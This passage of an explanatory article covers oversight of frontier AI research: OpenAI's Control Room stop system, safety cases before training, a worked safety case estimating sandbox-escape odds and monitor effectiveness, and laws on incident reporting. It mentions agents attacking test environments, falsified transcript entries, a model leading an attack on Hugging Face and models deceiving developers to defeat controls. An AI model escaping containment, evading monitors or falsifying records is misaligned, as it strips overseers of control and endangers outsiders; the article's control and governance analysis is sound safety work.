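Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November, shortens the last step. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that each research task has its own identifier, and the software running the model must get permission from Control Room before it produces an answer. Once someone decides to stop a task, it ends within 35 seconds. A monitoring model can also order a stop. If Control Room fails, it blocks requests to the models it covers until it recovers. That arrangement already applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

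Anthropic's announced fixes focus on preparation and supervision. Besides the checks on suppliers, it promised to monitor evaluation transcripts continuously and build better tools for investigating them. It also concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in.

### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan trace the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

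OpenAI adopted part of this idea on 28 September 2026, during its second pause. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or nuclear plant.

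The documents would cover training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to penalise models for cheating and to track whether models recognise when they are being tested. Developers would also have models attack the sandbox before a run, and store transcripts where nobody can alter them. Such storage would have helped METR's investigators, who found false entries in some of the July transcripts.

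卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of who would decide:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. A colleague outside the training team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it and assesses the risk independently.
3. The training team answers the objections.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research, and each can veto the run.
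5. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

A newly discovered problem that undermines the argument, such as a software flaw, would trigger a plan to pause every affected run. The senior leader in charge of training would answer for both the safety case and any incident, and OpenAI would consider this in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies and auditors would have access to the evidence.

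An individual veto improves on the unclear rights that Stelling and colleagues found, because one doubtful leader can stop a run. But everyone with a veto works for the company and may share its interest in finishing the run. The original proposal also covered only reinforcement learning. Control Room later widened the requirement so that every research task in which a model acts as an agent, including a test, needs an approved safety case.

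In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought that fully implementing it would be far better than current practice. Outsiders cannot easily judge how far OpenAI has implemented it. In November, OpenAI wrote that it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It added that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these judgements, which leaves it unclear when the group must be involved.

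### A safety case for one hacking evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to run a model 50 times against a simulated company network on its own premises, with the model's cyber safeguards off. A short safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chance that any of the 50 runs affects an outside system is below 1%. |
| Threat | The model can find new software flaws, may attack its own test environment and may try to contact agents in other runs. |
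| Isolation evidence | The test uses separate hardware with no route to the internet and no services shared between runs. Engineers have checked every connection, and equally capable agents have tried to escape. |
| Monitoring | A second model reads each action before it takes effect. The case reports how many simulated violations it missed. |
| Stopping rule | Contact with a decoy, or a failure of the monitor, ends the run automatically. A named person on duty can end all 50. A manager outside the research team must approve a restart. |
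| Remaining doubt | The environment may contain a flaw that the attacking agents missed or concealed, and the monitor may share their blind spots. |

If a developer claims that the chance of any escape in 50 runs is below 1%, the evidence needed can be calculated. If agents make 300 attempts to escape and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, by the 3/*n* rule. At that rate, the chance of at least one escape in 50 runs would be about 39%. A monitor that stopped nine out of ten escapes in time would reduce this to about 5%, which is still above the claimed limit. Without the monitor, the developer would need about 15,000 failed attempts to support the claim.

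These figures assume that the runs are independent and that an agent in an ordinary run is as likely to escape as one told to try. The second assumption probably overstates the danger. Even so, the calculation gives anyone writing a dissenting report specific claims to challenge. It also favours removing a connection over guarding it, since engineers can check that a cable is missing without running thousands of trials.

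The table resembles the procedure that Siddik proposed in July, after the first incidents. Besides checking tools, credentials and exit routes, evaluators would state the test's purpose and limits, keep network records and transcripts, and decide beforehand who can pause the test, who escalates a problem and who notifies the people affected. Siddik reasons that the test environment is part of the security boundary, so a score means little without an account of what contained the agent.

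Siddik's procedure is easier to adopt than a safety case, since a small team could complete it as a checklist. A safety case also has to explain why the completed steps make the test safe enough, which gives a reviewer grounds to refuse. AISI's October paper on technical best practice adds that a safety case written just before the formal tests comes too late if risks emerge while the model is still in training.

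### Which rules reach internal research?

Binding law mostly requires developers to describe their own precautions and report some failures. No rule described here sets a detailed standard for sealing a test environment.

| Rule | Force | Containment, audit or incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act is binding; signing the code is one way to show compliance | A framework sent to the EU's AI Office, security for the model, outside evaluation in many cases, and reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
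| California's SB 53 | Binding | A published framework that covers internal use, and reports of critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; no compulsory outside audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| US government testing and incident guidance | Voluntary | Tests by CAISI if the developer agrees; advice on network limits, monitoring and shutdown |
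| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary, with no legal means of enforcement | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |

These rules only partly cover internal research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for the California and EU rules, covers models it has released. It covers internal models only when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The internal model that led the attack on Hugging Face might be covered, but an agent that harms a stranger through an open connection might not.

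California's reporting rule has a similar gap. Under the version passed in 2025, a loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and the 2026 tests caused no known injuries. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This provision could apply to some of OpenAI's agents, but much less clearly to the misconfigured tests at Irregular.

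SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A regulator can check whether a company has kept a promise to use a closed network, but not a promise of "appropriate" isolation, so the law may reward vague promises unless regulators insist on detail.

The state laws also apply only to developers, not to independent evaluators such as Irregular or government bodies such as AISI. For those organisations, the contract with the developer has to specify who seals the environment, who can stop the test and who tells the victims.

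### The objections

Strict rules make research slower and more expensive, including some safety research. OpenAI says monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. If prices rose in proportion, a $168 run on Zero Energy would cost about $34 more. The total cost is unknown because, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors.

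Delay may matter more than money, because a developer that cannot test its model learns about its dangers later. OpenAI reduced this problem by moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. The graded approach also helps, because a written biology test does not have to wait for repairs to a hacking sandbox. A developer can also delay a release that would otherwise go ahead untested.

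Critics also worry that costly rules protect large companies from competition. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argues that the cost of monitoring will make leading models harder to build. Fixed costs probably burden a small laboratory more, since it needs as many people to cover a night shift as a large one does. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027. This could let the largest companies write rules that suit them.

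Basing the rules on a model's abilities addresses much of this objection. OpenAI's August monitoring requirement applied to tool-using training and tests for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and a small open model studied by a university team would fall well below that level. A small laboratory working with a dangerous model is harder to exempt, because its agents might attack people just as a large laboratory's might. Shared test facilities would let it meet the same standard at lower cost.

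The hardest objection is that a careful company may lose ground to a careless one. Under a clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework, quoted by AiNews, the company "may adjust" its requirements, after rigorous checks, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards everywhere.

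By the start of December, OpenAI was proposing shared standards so that companies taking more precautions would not be at a disadvantage. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross a set level of ability. The proposal left open who would enforce this. OpenAI also wanted to base the levels partly on how well a model predicts text, although its chief scientist accepts that this measure is hard to compare between laboratories.

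Competition is a weaker excuse for unsafe tests than for early releases. Closing a test network prevents a company's own agents from attacking strangers, whatever other companies do, whereas a company might argue that holding back a product achieves little if a rival sells a similar one. OpenAI paused twice in 2026 without knowing whether its competitors applied comparable standards, though the second pause lasted only 11 days.
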